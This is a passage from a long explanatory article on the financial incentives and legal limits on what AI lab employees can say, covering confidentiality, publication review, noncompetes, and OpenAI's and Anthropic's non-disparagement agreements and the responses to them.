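The belief also changes the value of pay. Suppose a grant vests in four equal yearly instalments and an employee has a 20% chance each year of losing her job to AI. The instalments have an 80%, 64%, 51% and 41% chance of arriving, so on average she gets 59% of the grant. A rival's offer that vests in full after one year would need to be only 74% as large to match it. Someone who expects to lose her job should therefore find it easier to leave for the fast-vesting offers that Google and Meta make. But if AI does replace researchers, the company that owns the AI will probably be worth far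 more, so she may want to collect as many of its shares as she can first.

The evidence doesn't settle which effect is larger. A good test would compare how often employees with short and long timelines leave the same lab, but nobody seems to have published one. Anthropic's staff talk about the danger more than most and leave less often, which fits the idea that the belief makes people stay, but their shares were also rising very fast. Three in five DeepMind leavers went to Anthropic, Meta or OpenAI, which suggests that people who leave one lab often join another. This is weak evidence that they think no other work matters as much, because well-paid specialists in most industries also move to competitors.

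Money and mission are hard to separate for a similar reason. Suppose an Anthropic engineer had $15 million in unvested shares when Meta offered her $100 million in 2025. If Meta's share price didn't change, staying would pay better as long as Anthropic's shares rose about sevenfold. Investors had valued the company at $61.5 billion that March. At the offering price in November 2026, its 13.4 billion shares were worth about $1.1 trillion, or 18 times as much. New shares diluted her stake, but probably not enough to make Meta's offer better. Nobody could have known this in 2025, but if she believed Anthropic was about to build the most important technology in history, she had reason to expect its shares to rise sharply. The same belief would have kept her there for both the money and the mission.

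According to Fore (2026), in *Anthropic's potential $2 trillion IPO could turn staff into millionaires*, Amodei has worried that some people join Anthropic for the money, so the company now asks candidates how they would feel if it gave up AI for safety reasons and its shares fell to zero. One candidate admitted that they would not be happy. Some applicants pay more than $4,000 for coaching, so many others have probably learned to give a more acceptable answer.

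People's decisions are more informative when money and mission favour different choices. Anthropic's seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, and all seven are still members of the company through which they control Anthropic, according to its prospectus. They presumably don't stay for the next instalment of shares, though they may well stay for the power. Coxon gave up shares to leave, so money can't explain his choice either. Most employees have never faced such a clear choice. The few hundred who joined Anthropic by 2023 will face one in 2027, when their original four-year grants will have fully vested and the last lock-ups will have ended. If most of them stay without large new grants, it will be much easier to believe they were there for the mission.

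## What are staff not allowed to say?

Employees at AI labs can't talk freely about their work. Most of the restrictions are common in the technology industry, but they matter more at frontier labs because the public has few other ways to learn what an unreleased model can do.

Suppose a researcher in San Francisco thinks her employer's next model is unsafe. She signed a confidentiality agreement when she joined but never promised not to criticise the company.

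### Confidential information

An AI lab employee's confidentiality agreement probably forbids her to tell anyone outside the company, including her family, about unreleased models, the methods and data behind them, internal test results or business plans. The agreement may have no end date, but it stops applying to a fact once the company publishes it. A launch date may therefore stay confidential for weeks and a training method for years.

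Trade secret law also restricts what staff may say. A trade secret is information that is valuable because it is secret and that the company takes reasonable steps to protect. An employee who wrongly discloses one may face a lawsuit or criminal charges, according to LawAI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation*. In practice, the company's quickest response is to dismiss the employee.

LawAI points out that a company with no wish to silence whistleblowers may still write a very broad agreement to be safe. Courts sometimes refuse to enforce such agreements against legitimate whistleblowers. But an employee can't be sure what a court will decide, and she could lose her job and a lot of money finding out, so she may stay quiet even if no court would enforce the agreement.

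Labs ask some outsiders to sign confidentiality agreements too. Anthropic has consulted dozens of religious scholars about Claude's moral character and required many of them to promise not to reveal its unpublished research, according to *Religious scholars met with Anthropic. What they heard stunned them* (2026), a New York Times report republished by The Salt Lake Tribune. The reporter still interviewed 20 of the thinkers involved. Mois Navon, an Orthodox rabbi and former computer engineer, recalled realising over dinner that Anthropic's leaders were "relating to it like a conscious being". The agreements evidently allowed some participants to describe their hosts' attitudes. Anthropic may not have minded, since its co-founder Chris Olah also gave the reporter an interview.

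One participant, writing for the interfaith group AI and Faith, had agreed to the Chatham House Rule, which let them report what people discussed but not who was there. Anthropic's agreements, by contrast, protected its research. The Catholic writer Luke Burgis turned down his invitation. 不懂经 reports that he suspected Anthropic wanted religious credibility for a direction it had already chosen, and that he did not want a relationship in which he couldn't speak freely.

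### Review before publication

A researcher normally needs the company's approval to publish a paper, since it could accidentally reveal a confidential method. Reviewers may also look for legal problems, dangerous details and anything that would embarrass the company. The researcher may never learn which of these concerns delayed her paper. She usually no longer needs approval after she leaves the company, but her confidentiality agreement still limits what she can publish.

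Miles Brundage, who last worked at OpenAI advising executives and the board on the company's readiness for AGI, gave publication limits as a reason for leaving in October 2024 after more than six years. In *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next*, he wrote that OpenAI had become so high-profile, and reviewed its output "from so many different angles", that he found it hard to publish on everything he cared about. He thought some limits were reasonable in industry and had helped write several versions of OpenAI's policy on them, but he wrote that "for me the constraints have become too much".

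Meyer (2024), in *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert*, summarised Brundage's account as OpenAI placing increasingly restrictive limits on what he could say. That is a little stronger than what Brundage wrote, since more reviewers can slow a paper down even if the rules stay the same. Brundage said he also left because he wanted to be less biased and thought he had already told OpenAI's leaders most of what they needed to hear. He said it was hard to know which reason mattered most.

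Google DeepMind tightened its review at about the same time. Researchers there often have to convince several staff members that a paper deserves publication, according to a Financial Times report quoted in Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025). A six-month embargo applies to "strategic" papers on generative AI. One researcher could not imagine the company now releasing "the transformer papers", the 2017 Google research behind nearly all current language models.

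Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* reports that researchers told the Financial Times DeepMind had held back work in which Google's own models performed worse than others, as well as work that exposed weaknesses in OpenAI's models. This is more worrying than a six-month embargo to protect a method from competitors, because a poor test score contains no method to protect. DeepMind replied that it remained committed to publishing and that its new policies would preserve its teams' ability to contribute to research elsewhere, Nolan reports.

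In late 2025 OpenAI faced a similar complaint about its research on jobs. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Accused of Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI In a Bad Light* cites a WIRED report that the company had become "more guarded" about publishing negative findings, such as evidence on the jobs AI might replace, and that at least two employees had left over this. One of them, the economist Tom Cunningham, told colleagues in a parting message that the team was torn between rigorous analysis and acting as OpenAI's advocate, according to WIRED. Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, told staff that OpenAI should build solutions to hard problems as well as publish research about them.

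eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research* reports that an OpenAI spokesperson defended the team's work, saying that it studied both the benefits of AI and the disruption it might cause. OpenAI had published some of that work, since METR's staff profile *Tom Cunningham* records that Cunningham co-authored research at OpenAI on how people use ChatGPT.

OpenAI has also kept publishing on jobs. In *The AI jobs transition framework*, it promised to share data widely on economic changes, and warned against overstating immediate disruption or understating the long-run impact. According to Morningstar's *Even OpenAI's top economist thinks the AI job apocalypse is overstated*, the study found that many of the occupations it examined were more likely to reorganise or expand than to lose jobs outright. That may well be right, but a reassuring study can't settle the dispute,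 because Cunningham's complaint was about what OpenAI chose not to publish.

Selective publication can mislead readers even if every paper is accurate. Suppose a lab completes twelve studies of AI and jobs, of which six find serious harm and six are reassuring. If it publishes all the reassuring studies but only two of the others, three-quarters of the published papers are reassuring, although the evidence inside the company was evenly split.

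### The press, other teams and the stock market

Companies usually allow only authorised staff to speak to journalists on the company's behalf. Because this is a workplace policy, the company enforces it through warnings and dismissal, and it normally ends when the employee leaves. It explains why so much reporting about labs relies on unnamed sources. Three current and two former DeepMind employees talked to Nolan about morale, for example, and the article names none of them. Readers can't check how senior an unnamed critic is or whether she has a grudge. When employees do publish under their own names, they often say they speak only for themselves, as Joe Carlsmith did. This makes clear that the opinions aren't the company's, but it doesn't allow them to reveal confidential facts.

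Labs also keep secrets from their own staff. In July 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had limited access to sensitive projects through a policy called "information tenting". While the company was developing o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers, staff had to check that a colleague was part of the project before discussing it in a shared office. Such a restriction lasts until the company announces the project or lets more people in, and the company enforces much of it through computer permissions.

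Internal secrecy affects how much an insider's testimony is worth. An engineer who says she saw no safety testing may be telling the truth about her own team while another team tests the model. A colleague who assures the public that the testing is thorough may know just as little. Secrecy can also weaken safety work, because researchers can't object to results they haven't seen.

Around the time of a stock-market listing in the United States, securities law also restricts how a company promotes itself outside its prospectus, the official document for investors. This "quiet period" usually lasts until 25 days after trading begins, which for Anthropic would be 14 December 2026. The restriction applies to the company and the people who speak for it. A researcher's warning that AI might kill everyone is unlikely to promote the shares, but a cautious legal department may still tell all staff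 to say nothing.

Insider-trading law has no such end date. Suppose the researcher learns that a failed safety test will delay an important launch by six months. If she tells her brother and he sells the company's shares, both could be in serious legal trouble. A public warning is different because it reaches all investors at once, though it would probably still break her confidentiality agreement.

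### Waiting to join a rival

A noncompete restricts where people can work, not what they can say. But it makes leaving harder, and in Britain it can delay when they can speak as former employees.

The length of DeepMind's noncompetes depends on seniority, according to former employees cited in TechSpot's *Former DeepMind director slams noncompete clauses*. People working on its Gemini models often get six-month noncompetes, and senior researchers may get a year. DeepMind puts some of these staff on "garden leave", on full pay but unable to start work elsewhere. TechRepublic's *Some AI Talent 'In Despair' Reportedly About Google DeepMind's Noncompete Rules* quotes one former employee who asked who would want to hire somebody who couldn't start for a year, and added, "That's forever in AI."

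In November 2026, METR found that the length of task models can complete was doubling every 3.6 months. At that pace, it would grow about tenfold during a year's leave. This supports both sides of the argument, because the researcher falls badly behind, but what she knows about Gemini also becomes much less useful to a competitor, as DeepMind wants.

Someone on garden leave is normally still an employee, so the company's press rules and her other duties usually still apply. A researcher who resigns in San Francisco could give an interview the next day, as long as she reveals nothing confidential. A DeepMind researcher in London might have to wait up to a year or risk losing her pay for the leave. She could in principle refuse the leave and speak sooner, but DeepMind might then sue her for breach of contract.

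The British government has considered restricting noncompetes. Its options included a ban like California's, or a ban only for people earning less than a threshold, possibly £125,140, according to Global Workplace Insider's *Government consults on major reform of non-compete clauses* (2025). The competition authority, the CMA (2026), preferred a ban below a threshold and a legal limit on the length of noncompetes above it. Many DeepMind researchers probably earn more than £125,140, so the limit on length would matter more to them than the ban.

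In October 2026 the prime minister, Andy Burnham, promised a law to curb noncompetes, saying that some companies had gone "too far" (James, 2026, *Non-compete clauses which 'trap' workers to be prevented under new law*). A month earlier Inherent Labs, a start-up founded by former DeepMind staff, had published an open letter against noncompetes, long notice periods and garden leave. Twenty founders signed it, according to *Велика Британія планує скасувати правила неконкуренції, що розлютили ШІ стартапи* (Сизов, 2026).

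*Banning non-competes is a hollow victory* (Ward-Brennan, 2026) argues that companies will use more garden leave if they lose noncompetes. That could be worse for a researcher who wants to speak out, because she remains an employee during garden leave, whereas a noncompete starts after the job ends. The UK government has said it will also look at long notice periods, but Law360's *Budget Offers Slim Clarity On UK's Employment Law Priorities* reports that the autumn Budget gave employers little clarity about its plans.

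### Five things she might say

Suppose the researcher in San Francisco decides to warn the public while she still works at the lab. Under an ordinary confidentiality agreement, five possible statements would probably stand as follows:

| Her statement | Can she say it? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| "Nobody knows how to make models like these safe." | Yes | It is an opinion and reveals nothing internal |
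| "I think there is a 15% chance that AI will kill everyone." | Yes | It is her own estimate about AI in general |
| "In our tests, the new model helped a beginner through most of the steps for growing a pathogen." | Probably not | The result is unpublished and could be dangerous |
| "They are launching it on 12 March." | Probably not | The date is confidential until the company announces it |
| "A colleague told me that we would fail a proper audit." | Unclear | It may be gossip, or it may reveal what an internal review found |

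A "yes" here means she would not break her confidentiality agreement. Her manager may still be angry, and the company may have a separate policy on public statements. The law may also protect her if she reports the pathogen result to a government agency instead of the public.

A small change in wording can affect whether staff may say something. If an employee says there is a 15% chance that *the next model* will escape her company's control, listeners will reasonably guess that she has seen something in the tests. It is also doubtful whether she may say "I have seen results that frighten me, but I can't describe them", because that reveals that frightening results exist.

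The colleague's remark is the hardest case. If he was only giving his opinion of the industry, she can probably repeat it, though he may never trust her again. If he was describing a confidential review, she would be revealing its conclusion second-hand. She could leave out his name, but on a small team everyone may know who it was. Jacob Coxon mostly avoided this problem by describing what many colleagues believed. His critics then complained that he gave no specifics, a complaint that employees who follow the rules will often face.

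### The case for secrecy

A lab has good reasons to keep some things secret. The most valuable secrets are a model's weights, the numbers it learns during training. Anyone who copies them can run the model without paying to train it, and can often remove its safeguards. LawAI warns that if the law protected every disclosure about frontier models, a company could obtain a competitor's weights and algorithms just by hiring someone with access to them. Developers would then have less reason to pay for research. A foreign government could recruit employees in the same way.

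Publishing safety findings can also be dangerous. If a researcher published exactly how a beginner got a chatbot's help with a pathogen, other people could ask the same questions. Reports on misuse may contain customers' private conversations with a chatbot, which the customers have not agreed to make public.

Fear of an AI race is another argument for secrecy. The transformer papers helped every competitor, including some that Google's own researchers may consider reckless. Someone who wants AI to develop more slowly might be glad that DeepMind now shares fewer of its methods, even though it does so for commercial reasons.

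These arguments justify hiding weights, valuable methods and dangerous instructions, but not a poor benchmark score or a forecast of job losses, which would embarrass the company without helping anyone steal a model. For a safety test, a lab could often publish the conclusion and withhold the details. If a lab reported that "the model gave beginners substantial help with a biological weapon", the public would learn what it most needs to know without learning how to repeat the experiment.

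Outsiders cannot check a conclusion published without its evidence. Brundage compares this problem to arms control, where countries struggle to prove they are obeying a treaty without revealing military secrets. He wants research into how companies can demonstrate safety while protecting information that others could misuse. A partial answer is to let an independent body see the evidence and publish its judgement, as METR did at Anthropic. The public then has to trust METR, but METR, unlike Anthropic, does not sell the model.

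### Informal pressure

Some pressure to keep quiet comes from personal and working relationships rather than contracts. A researcher may have friends at the lab, and she will probably want a reference from her manager. If she criticises the company, colleagues may stop inviting her to meetings or telling her about their work. This pressure is difficult to prove because nobody has to threaten her.

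One person interviewed by New York Magazine compared leaving a lab to giving up a nationality. In 不懂经's Chinese translation, Daniel Kokotajlo remembered a researcher telling him that he was nothing now and asking who would protect him. Coxon said that staying at a lab can be a way of coping with powerlessness, because an employee at least gets to watch the next model being trained. People who feel this way have something to lose by speaking out, even if they have sold enough shares to retire.

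Generous offers may also put pressure on departing staff. When Brundage left, OpenAI offered him funding, computing credits and early access to models for his independent work. Meyer reports that he had not decided whether to accept, because he thought such help might compromise his independence or appear to. OpenAI may simply have wanted his research to succeed, but a critic who relies on a company for early access knows that the company can withdraw it.

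Senior people can also get into trouble for what they publish. Before OpenAI's board briefly removed Sam Altman in 2023, he berated Helen Toner, an outside director, for co-writing a safety paper that implicitly criticised the company. Toner helped oversee Altman, so a junior researcher could reasonably expect a worse reaction to a similar paper.

Employees may, however, exaggerate the danger of speaking up. Brundage told colleagues in his farewell message that people almost always overestimate how much raising concerns will hurt them. But his job as a senior adviser was to raise concerns, so he may have suffered less for it than most would. He was also talking about speaking up inside the company, where confidentiality is much less of an obstacle.

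### How to read silence

Brundage's own departure shows how easily people can mistake a polite exit for a lack of serious criticism. His farewell post praised OpenAI, encouraged people to work there and thanked Altman among those who had commented on drafts, but it also said that neither OpenAI nor any other frontier lab was ready for AGI. OpenAI said it was "excited to learn from his work". Less than five months later, he publicly accused the company of "rewriting history" about its cautious release of GPT-2, a 2019 language model (Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history*).

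The harder it is for former staff to speak publicly, the less we can infer from their silence. Suppose 100 people leave a lab and 30 of them have serious worries about safety. If only one in five of the worried people speaks publicly, 94 people stay silent, and 24 of them, or 26%, are worried. That is close to the original 30%, so we learn almost nothing from a person's silence. If four in five of the worried people spoke, only 6 of the 76 silent leavers, or 8%, would be worried, and silence would be fairly reassuring.

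Frontier labs are probably closer to the first case, especially since some people who left OpenAI before 2024 had promised never to criticise it. But even in that case, 70 of the 94 silent people have no serious worries, so anyone who assumes that every quiet departure hides a scandal would be wrong about three times out of four.

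## How did OpenAI make departing staff choose between silence and equity?

Until May 2024, people leaving OpenAI had to promise never to criticise the company or risk losing equity they had already earned. *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can't* (Piper, 2024) revealed the practice on the news site Vox on 17 May, days after Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike resigned. People were wondering why former staff said so little about the departures, as Leike's first announcement was just "I resigned." On 22 May, Vox published a second article by Piper, with documents ex-employees had given her.

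OpenAI had asked departing staff to sign non-disparagement agreements since at least 2017, when the company was a non-profit and its staff had no equity to lose, according to *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, a post on the forum LessWrong. The provision threatening their equity dates from 2019.

### How the papers worked together

OpenAI's employees held their profit units through a holding company called Aestas. Under OpenAI's *Amended and Restated Limited Liability Company Agreement of Aestas, LLC* (2023), someone who left had 60 days to sign a "general release of claims". If she didn't, the company would cancel all her units, including vested ones, effective the day she left. She would also have to return any money she had received from them since then. The release had to be in a form acceptable to the company, so she couldn't substitute a milder one of her own.

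Few new recruits would have noticed a problem, since many companies ask for a general release and nothing in the clause mentioned criticism.

When an employee resigned, OpenAI reminded her by letter that she had to sign a release within 60 days to keep her vested units. The release that OpenAI (2024) gave to people leaving that year required her to give up her legal claims and refrain from "disparaging" or "derogatory" statements "reasonably calculated to harm OpenAI's reputation", with no end date and no exception for true statements. This also covered remarks about the company's directors, officers and investors. She had to keep the release's terms secret "now and forever" from everyone except her lawyer, tax adviser, accountant and immediate family. If OpenAI proved that she had broken these promises, it could recover her equity, damages and its legal costs.

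In return, OpenAI let her keep the units that had already vested. It offered no severance pay or anything else of value.

The release became void if the departing employee didn't sign it within seven days. The holding company's deadline was 53 days later, but anyone who missed the first deadline would have had nothing to sign unless OpenAI sent another copy. When one employee asked for another week to review the papers, a company representative insisted on the original seven days. Another, who wanted two more weeks, received an email warning that "if you don't sign, it could impact your equity".

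The parts of the arrangement reinforced each other. The equity gave people a reason to sign, and the short deadline left them little time to find a lawyer. The secrecy clause stopped those who had signed from warning colleagues who might leave next.

One former employee hired a lawyer and refused to sign the first version. OpenAI stopped threatening to cancel his units and instead told him that he could not take part in future tender offers unless he signed. The holding company's agreement let its manager decide who could sell, so the former employee might have kept valuable units that he could never sell. OpenAI could have excluded him from sales and still truthfully said that it had never taken back anyone's vested equity.

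### A leaver with $2 million

Suppose an engineer leaves OpenAI in early 2024 with $2 million in vested units. She has no plans to criticise the company but would like to be able to. When the release arrives, she has a week to choose between that freedom and her units.

| What she does | Her $2 million | What she can say |
|---|---|---|
| Signs and keeps her promise | She keeps the units and may sell when OpenAI allows it | Nothing disparaging, for life, and not even that she signed |
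| Signs and later criticises OpenAI | OpenAI may try to recover the units, damages and legal costs | She has said it, but broken the agreement |
| Refuses to sign | OpenAI may cancel the units or stop her selling them | Anything that isn't confidential |

A worried employee would understandably sign. If she thinks there is a 25% chance that OpenAI would carry out its threat, refusing costs her $500,000 on average. At 5%, it still costs $100,000, and in return she gets only a freedom she may never use. If the units are most of her savings, even a small chance of losing them may be unacceptable.

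If her units triple in value, she would risk losing $6 million by criticising OpenAI. Former staff would therefore have more to lose by warning people about the company as it became more successful.

### Could OpenAI have enforced it?

Chambord Benton-Hayes, a California employment lawyer, told Vox that threatening to take back vested equity was "egregious and unusual". A former employee who had signed the release wrote in the discussion under the canaries post that, according to later legal advice, the whole agreement was unlikely to be enforceable.

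One problem was that each side of a contract has to give the other something, which lawyers call consideration, and OpenAI was offering people units they had already earned. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Call for attorneys for OpenAI employees and ex-employees*, raised another problem. It argued that staff had agreed to sign a general release on leaving, which most people would not expect to include a lifelong ban on criticism. The post called the agreement "completely unenforceable", but its author had not seen the contracts or researched California law.

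OpenAI could have replied that the employee never owned the units unconditionally, because the holding company's agreement had always required a release. That is a reasonable argument for making her give up legal claims, but a much weaker one for making her give up criticism. The release also said that if a court struck out one term, the others would still apply, so an employee might have won back the right to criticise OpenAI but not the right to sue it.

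Even a threat that would fail in court can keep people quiet. OpenAI could leave the engineer out of the next tender offer without suing her. She would then have to take the company to private arbitration, where the loser pays the winner's legal fees. Suppose she has an 80% chance of winning and each side spends $200,000 on lawyers. Losing would cost her $2.4 million, so the dispute costs her $480,000 on average, even though she will probably win. She may also wait a long time for her money, while the dispute would matter little to OpenAI.

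Jacob Hilton, a former OpenAI employee who had signed one of these agreements, thought the company would have looked extremely bad if it had enforced one. He therefore thought their main effect depended on how constrained people felt. Some may have felt very constrained, while others may never have noticed the clause.

Another former employee, who had moved to the testing group METR, had assumed the clause didn't cover reasonable, factual criticism and couldn't recall financial penalties affecting any decision. But having signed probably had some influence, because labs share secrets more readily with people known to keep their word. This person thought ordinary confidentiality agreements, the labs' informal power and a wish to remain neutral discouraged criticism more than the clause did. The clause was therefore only part of the reason former staff said so little, and removing it would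 not make all of them talk.

### Daniel Kokotajlo's refusal

Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024, refused to sign. He wrote publicly that he had quit after "losing confidence that it would behave responsibly around the time of AGI". When Piper's first article appeared, he believed he had given up what would probably have become a huge sum of money.

Kokotajlo did not lose his equity. The following week, OpenAI told former employees that it had not cancelled any vested units and would not do so, whether or not they had signed, according to CNBC (2024). His decision is still good evidence that he meant what he said, because he made it without knowing this. Unlike Jacob Coxon, who gave up only unvested shares, he was prepared to lose equity he had already earned.

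OpenAI's contracts allowed it to try to take back departing employees' vested equity, but the company says it never did. Later accounts sometimes confuse the threat with what happened. In a letter to Sam Altman, Warren and Trahan (2024), two Democratic members of Congress, wrote that departing employees would lose all their vested equity if they criticised the company.

### What Altman had signed

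OpenAI first told Piper that it had never cancelled anyone's vested equity and would not do so if people refused to sign. Her sources close to the company understood this to be a change of policy. When she asked a spokesperson whether it was, the spokesperson replied, "This statement reflects reality."

Altman apologised on X the next day, 18 May. He repeated that the company had never taken back vested equity, but admitted that its exit documents had contained a provision about "potential equity cancellation". He called this one of the few times he had been "genuinely embarrassed" as head of OpenAI, and wrote, "i did not know this was happening and i should have."

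The documents that Vox published made this harder to believe. Altman's signature appears three times at the end of the April 2023 agreement that allowed OpenAI to cancel units. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, had signed the letter telling departing employees that they had to sign a release to keep their equity. OpenAI didn't answer directly when Vox asked how the clauses could have got into the agreement without Altman's knowledge.

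Altman said he hadn't known about the threat to equity, but he signed an agreement that states it plainly. His signature doesn't prove that he had read or remembered one clause on page 51 of a long legal document. He could also have read the clause without knowing about the lifelong ban on criticism, because the clause required only a release of claims and the ban was in the release itself. At best, he didn't find out what the agreement said before signing it, though it let his company take back its employees' pay.

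Kwon told staff that his team had noticed the provision about a month earlier and that he was to blame for how long it had lasted. By his account, OpenAI knew about the problem for several weeks before it told former employees that their equity was safe, which it did only after Piper published the story.

Some former staff did not believe the explanations. Fortune (2025) reported that Todor Markov, a researcher who had left OpenAI for Anthropic, declared in an April 2025 court filing that Altman had "directly lied to employees about the extent of his knowledge and involvement" in company practices. Twelve former employees submitted the filing in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Markov was working for a competitor when he made this accusation, which is not a court finding.

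### Who got their freedom back

Altman and other executives answered employees' questions about the contract at a meeting on 22 May, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Leaders Address Staff Concerns Over Equity, Johansson* (2024). The next day, OpenAI sent former employees a memo in which it promised not to enforce their non-disparagement terms and said it would remove such terms from its standard exit papers.

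OpenAI released former staff from their promise not to criticise the company "unless the nondisparagement provision was mutual", meaning that OpenAI had also promised not to criticise them. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) therefore described the memo as freeing a majority of past employees.

The exception probably affected only a few people, but they included some of the most important. In the discussion under the canaries post, Piper wrote that the exception covered Sutskever and probably Anthropic's leaders, who had left OpenAI a few years earlier. This is another reason not to read much into Sutskever's friendly farewell. If Anthropic's founders were still bound in 2025, the agreement did not stop Benjamin Mann from publicly criticizing OpenAI that year.

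The canaries post estimated that more than 500 people might have signed, but only five had publicly reported their release when the post was published. Its title refers to "warrant canaries", statements in which a company says that the government has never forced it to hand over customers' data. If the company later deletes the statement, readers can infer that the government has probably done so. The post asked former OpenAI employees who were free to criticise the company to say so publicly, so that other people's silence would be more informative.

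OpenAI may have kept its promise despite the low number. One person who had worked there in 2017 received an email cancelling the ban on criticism but not the ban on mentioning the agreement. Announcing the release would have revealed the agreement, so this person wrote back to ask for permission. Others may have wanted to avoid a public controversy.

Piper was confident that OpenAI had released nearly everyone. The half a dozen or so former employees she had been in touch with before the memo all later told her that OpenAI had released them. She also heard from many others, but from nobody the company had left out. People who signed before 2019 didn't always receive an email, but OpenAI's human resources department released those who asked.

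The wording of the emails still mattered. In some, OpenAI said it was releasing the person, but in others it said only that it "does not intend to enforce" the agreement. OpenAI could change its mind, and the release allowed amendments only in a document signed by both parties. A cautious former employee might have wanted a signed amendment before saying anything that could put their equity at risk.

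### Anthropic's agreements

Anthropic also used non-disparagement agreements. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, wrote in the summer of 2024 that he knew from private information that Anthropic had asked at least some employees to sign one and keep it secret. Nanda then confirmed in *Neel Nanda's Shortform* that he had signed one.

Neel Nanda, who studies the inner workings of AI models, left Anthropic in mid-2022 after six months. Anthropic paid him cash to sign an agreement, and he had no equity for the company to threaten. He and Anthropic each promised not to make "any disparaging or untrue remark" about the other and to keep the agreement's "terms and existence" confidential. He could still report crimes to the police and breaches to regulators, and make disclosures that British whistleblowing law protects. Anthropic paid for an independent lawyer, who negotiated some changes for him.

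Anthropic's offer was much fairer than OpenAI's, because Nanda would have lost only a new payment if he had refused. He had time to get advice, and Anthropic gave up its own right to criticise him. But he later thought he had undervalued his freedom to speak and had not seriously considered walking away. The effect on the public was similar in both cases, because outsiders could not know that Anthropic had paid for his silence.

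Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, replied on LessWrong that the company had never tied such agreements to vested equity. He said Anthropic had included non-disparagement terms by default in its severance agreements and in some employment contracts outside the United States. It had decided this conflicted with its mission and had been removing the terms since 1 June, nine days after OpenAI's memo. Anyone who had signed was now free to say so, he wrote, and Anthropic would not use the agreements against people raising safety concerns.

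He also wrote that some earlier agreements had been unclear about whether people could mention them, but Nanda's clearly barred him from mentioning it. When Habryka pressed him, McCandlish wrote in *All of Sam McCandlish's Comments + Replies* that "we're not claiming that Anthropic never offered a confidential non-disparagement agreement", and added that the company would honor its mutual agreements. Anthropic released Nanda from his agreement when he asked.

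Companies normally offer severance agreements to people they dismiss, so many people who left Anthropic probably never saw these terms. One employee who left in June 2023 said he had received no such offer. A start-up founder pointed out that standard severance letters from a leading investor and a leading law firm contained both clauses, so Anthropic more likely copied ordinary legal language than set out to silence critics. But the company's leaders were asking the public to trust them with an unusually dangerous technology, and they apparently didn't question this language until OpenAI's terms were in the news.

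Nanda's first comments after his release were mild. He said he liked Anthropic and would seriously consider working there again, but worried that it was willing to advance AI capabilities and make the race worse.

### The "Right to Warn" letter

On 4 June 2024, less than two weeks after OpenAI's memo, 13 current and former lab employees published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. According to VentureBeat, 11 were from OpenAI. The other two were a current Google DeepMind employee who had previously worked at Anthropic and a former DeepMind researcher. SiliconANGLE's *In public letter, former OpenAI researchers urge increased transparency on AI risks* (2024) reported that three prominent computer scientists, Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, endorsed the letter.

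The letter asked AI companies to make four commitments:

1. They would not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism of a company over risk.
2. They would give staff a verifiably anonymous way to report concerns.
3. They would support a culture in which staff can raise criticism about risk with regulators and the public.
4. They would not punish employees who publicly share confidential information about risks after other ways of reporting have failed.

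OpenAI had already promised most of the first. The fourth would require much more, because it would let an employee break her confidentiality agreement in some cases. *My Perspective On "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence"*, by the signatory William Saunders, separates trade secrets from other confidential information, such as internal discussions and facts about safety systems that give the company no competitive advantage. By his definitions, the news that a model failed a safety test is usually confidential but not a trade secret.

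This distinction answers part of the companies' case for secrecy, but a lab could still object that the employee herself would decide when the other channels had failed. She might go public because the company had investigated her concern and disagreed with her. An independent body that could hear her complaint would reduce this problem, because someone other than her and the company could judge it.

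### The complaint to the SEC

That summer, whistleblowers complained to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets, about OpenAI's agreements. In a letter of 1 July, they asked the agency's chair, Gary Gensler, to enforce its rules against agreements that discourage people from going to regulators, according to the Associated Press' *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees*. In a letter to Altman on 1 August, the Republican senator Chuck Grassley (2024) worried that the agreements might be stopping staff from making legally protected disclosures.

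The release that Vox published only partly supports this complaint. It expressly allowed former employees to file charges with government agencies, give them information and take part in their investigations, but required them to give up any money they might recover as a result. Regulators sometimes pay whistleblowers for useful information, and the prospect of a reward may persuade someone to take the risk. The complaint also covered OpenAI's employment contracts and other agreements, which may have been more restrictive.

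It is unclear what the SEC did about it. The SEC normally keeps investigations confidential and can close one without announcing it, so the agency's silence doesn't show that OpenAI had obeyed the rules.

### Exit terms in 2026

Labs seldom publish the exit documents they give departing staff, and the public learned about OpenAI's only because former employees leaked them. It is therefore hard to establish what someone leaving a lab in 2026 signs. OpenAI and Anthropic have both said they removed non-disparagement terms from their standard agreements. Either company could still negotiate a special agreement with a senior executive, as OpenAI's exception for mutual clauses shows.

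Former employees' behaviour suggests that the change was real. Coxon and Miles Brundage both publicly criticised OpenAI after leaving, and Coxon still held equity in the company. Criticising OpenAI would have been risky for either of them if he had signed the 2024 release and the company had been willing to enforce it.

OpenAI's control over share sales remains a concern. In 2024 the company told Vox that former employees had historically been able to sell at the same price wherever they worked, and that it didn't expect this to change. Its August 2026 buyback was open to former staff, but they will depend on OpenAI's goodwill to sell until it lists its shares, as Anthropic has done.

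Neither company's promise applies to Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI, and it is unclear what their departing staff agree to. Staff at these companies are mostly paid in shares of listed companies, so a threat to block a tender offer would have little effect. They could still accept money in return for silence, as Nanda did, and outsiders wouldn't know if the agreement were secret.

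## When does the law protect an employee who speaks?

OpenAI and Anthropic have promised not to use their old contracts against most critics, but staff who rely on these promises depend on the company's goodwill. Whistleblower laws give some employees a right that the company can't withdraw. These laws forbid retaliation, such as dismissal or demotion, against insiders for reporting wrongdoing or danger. They protect fewer statements than many people assume.

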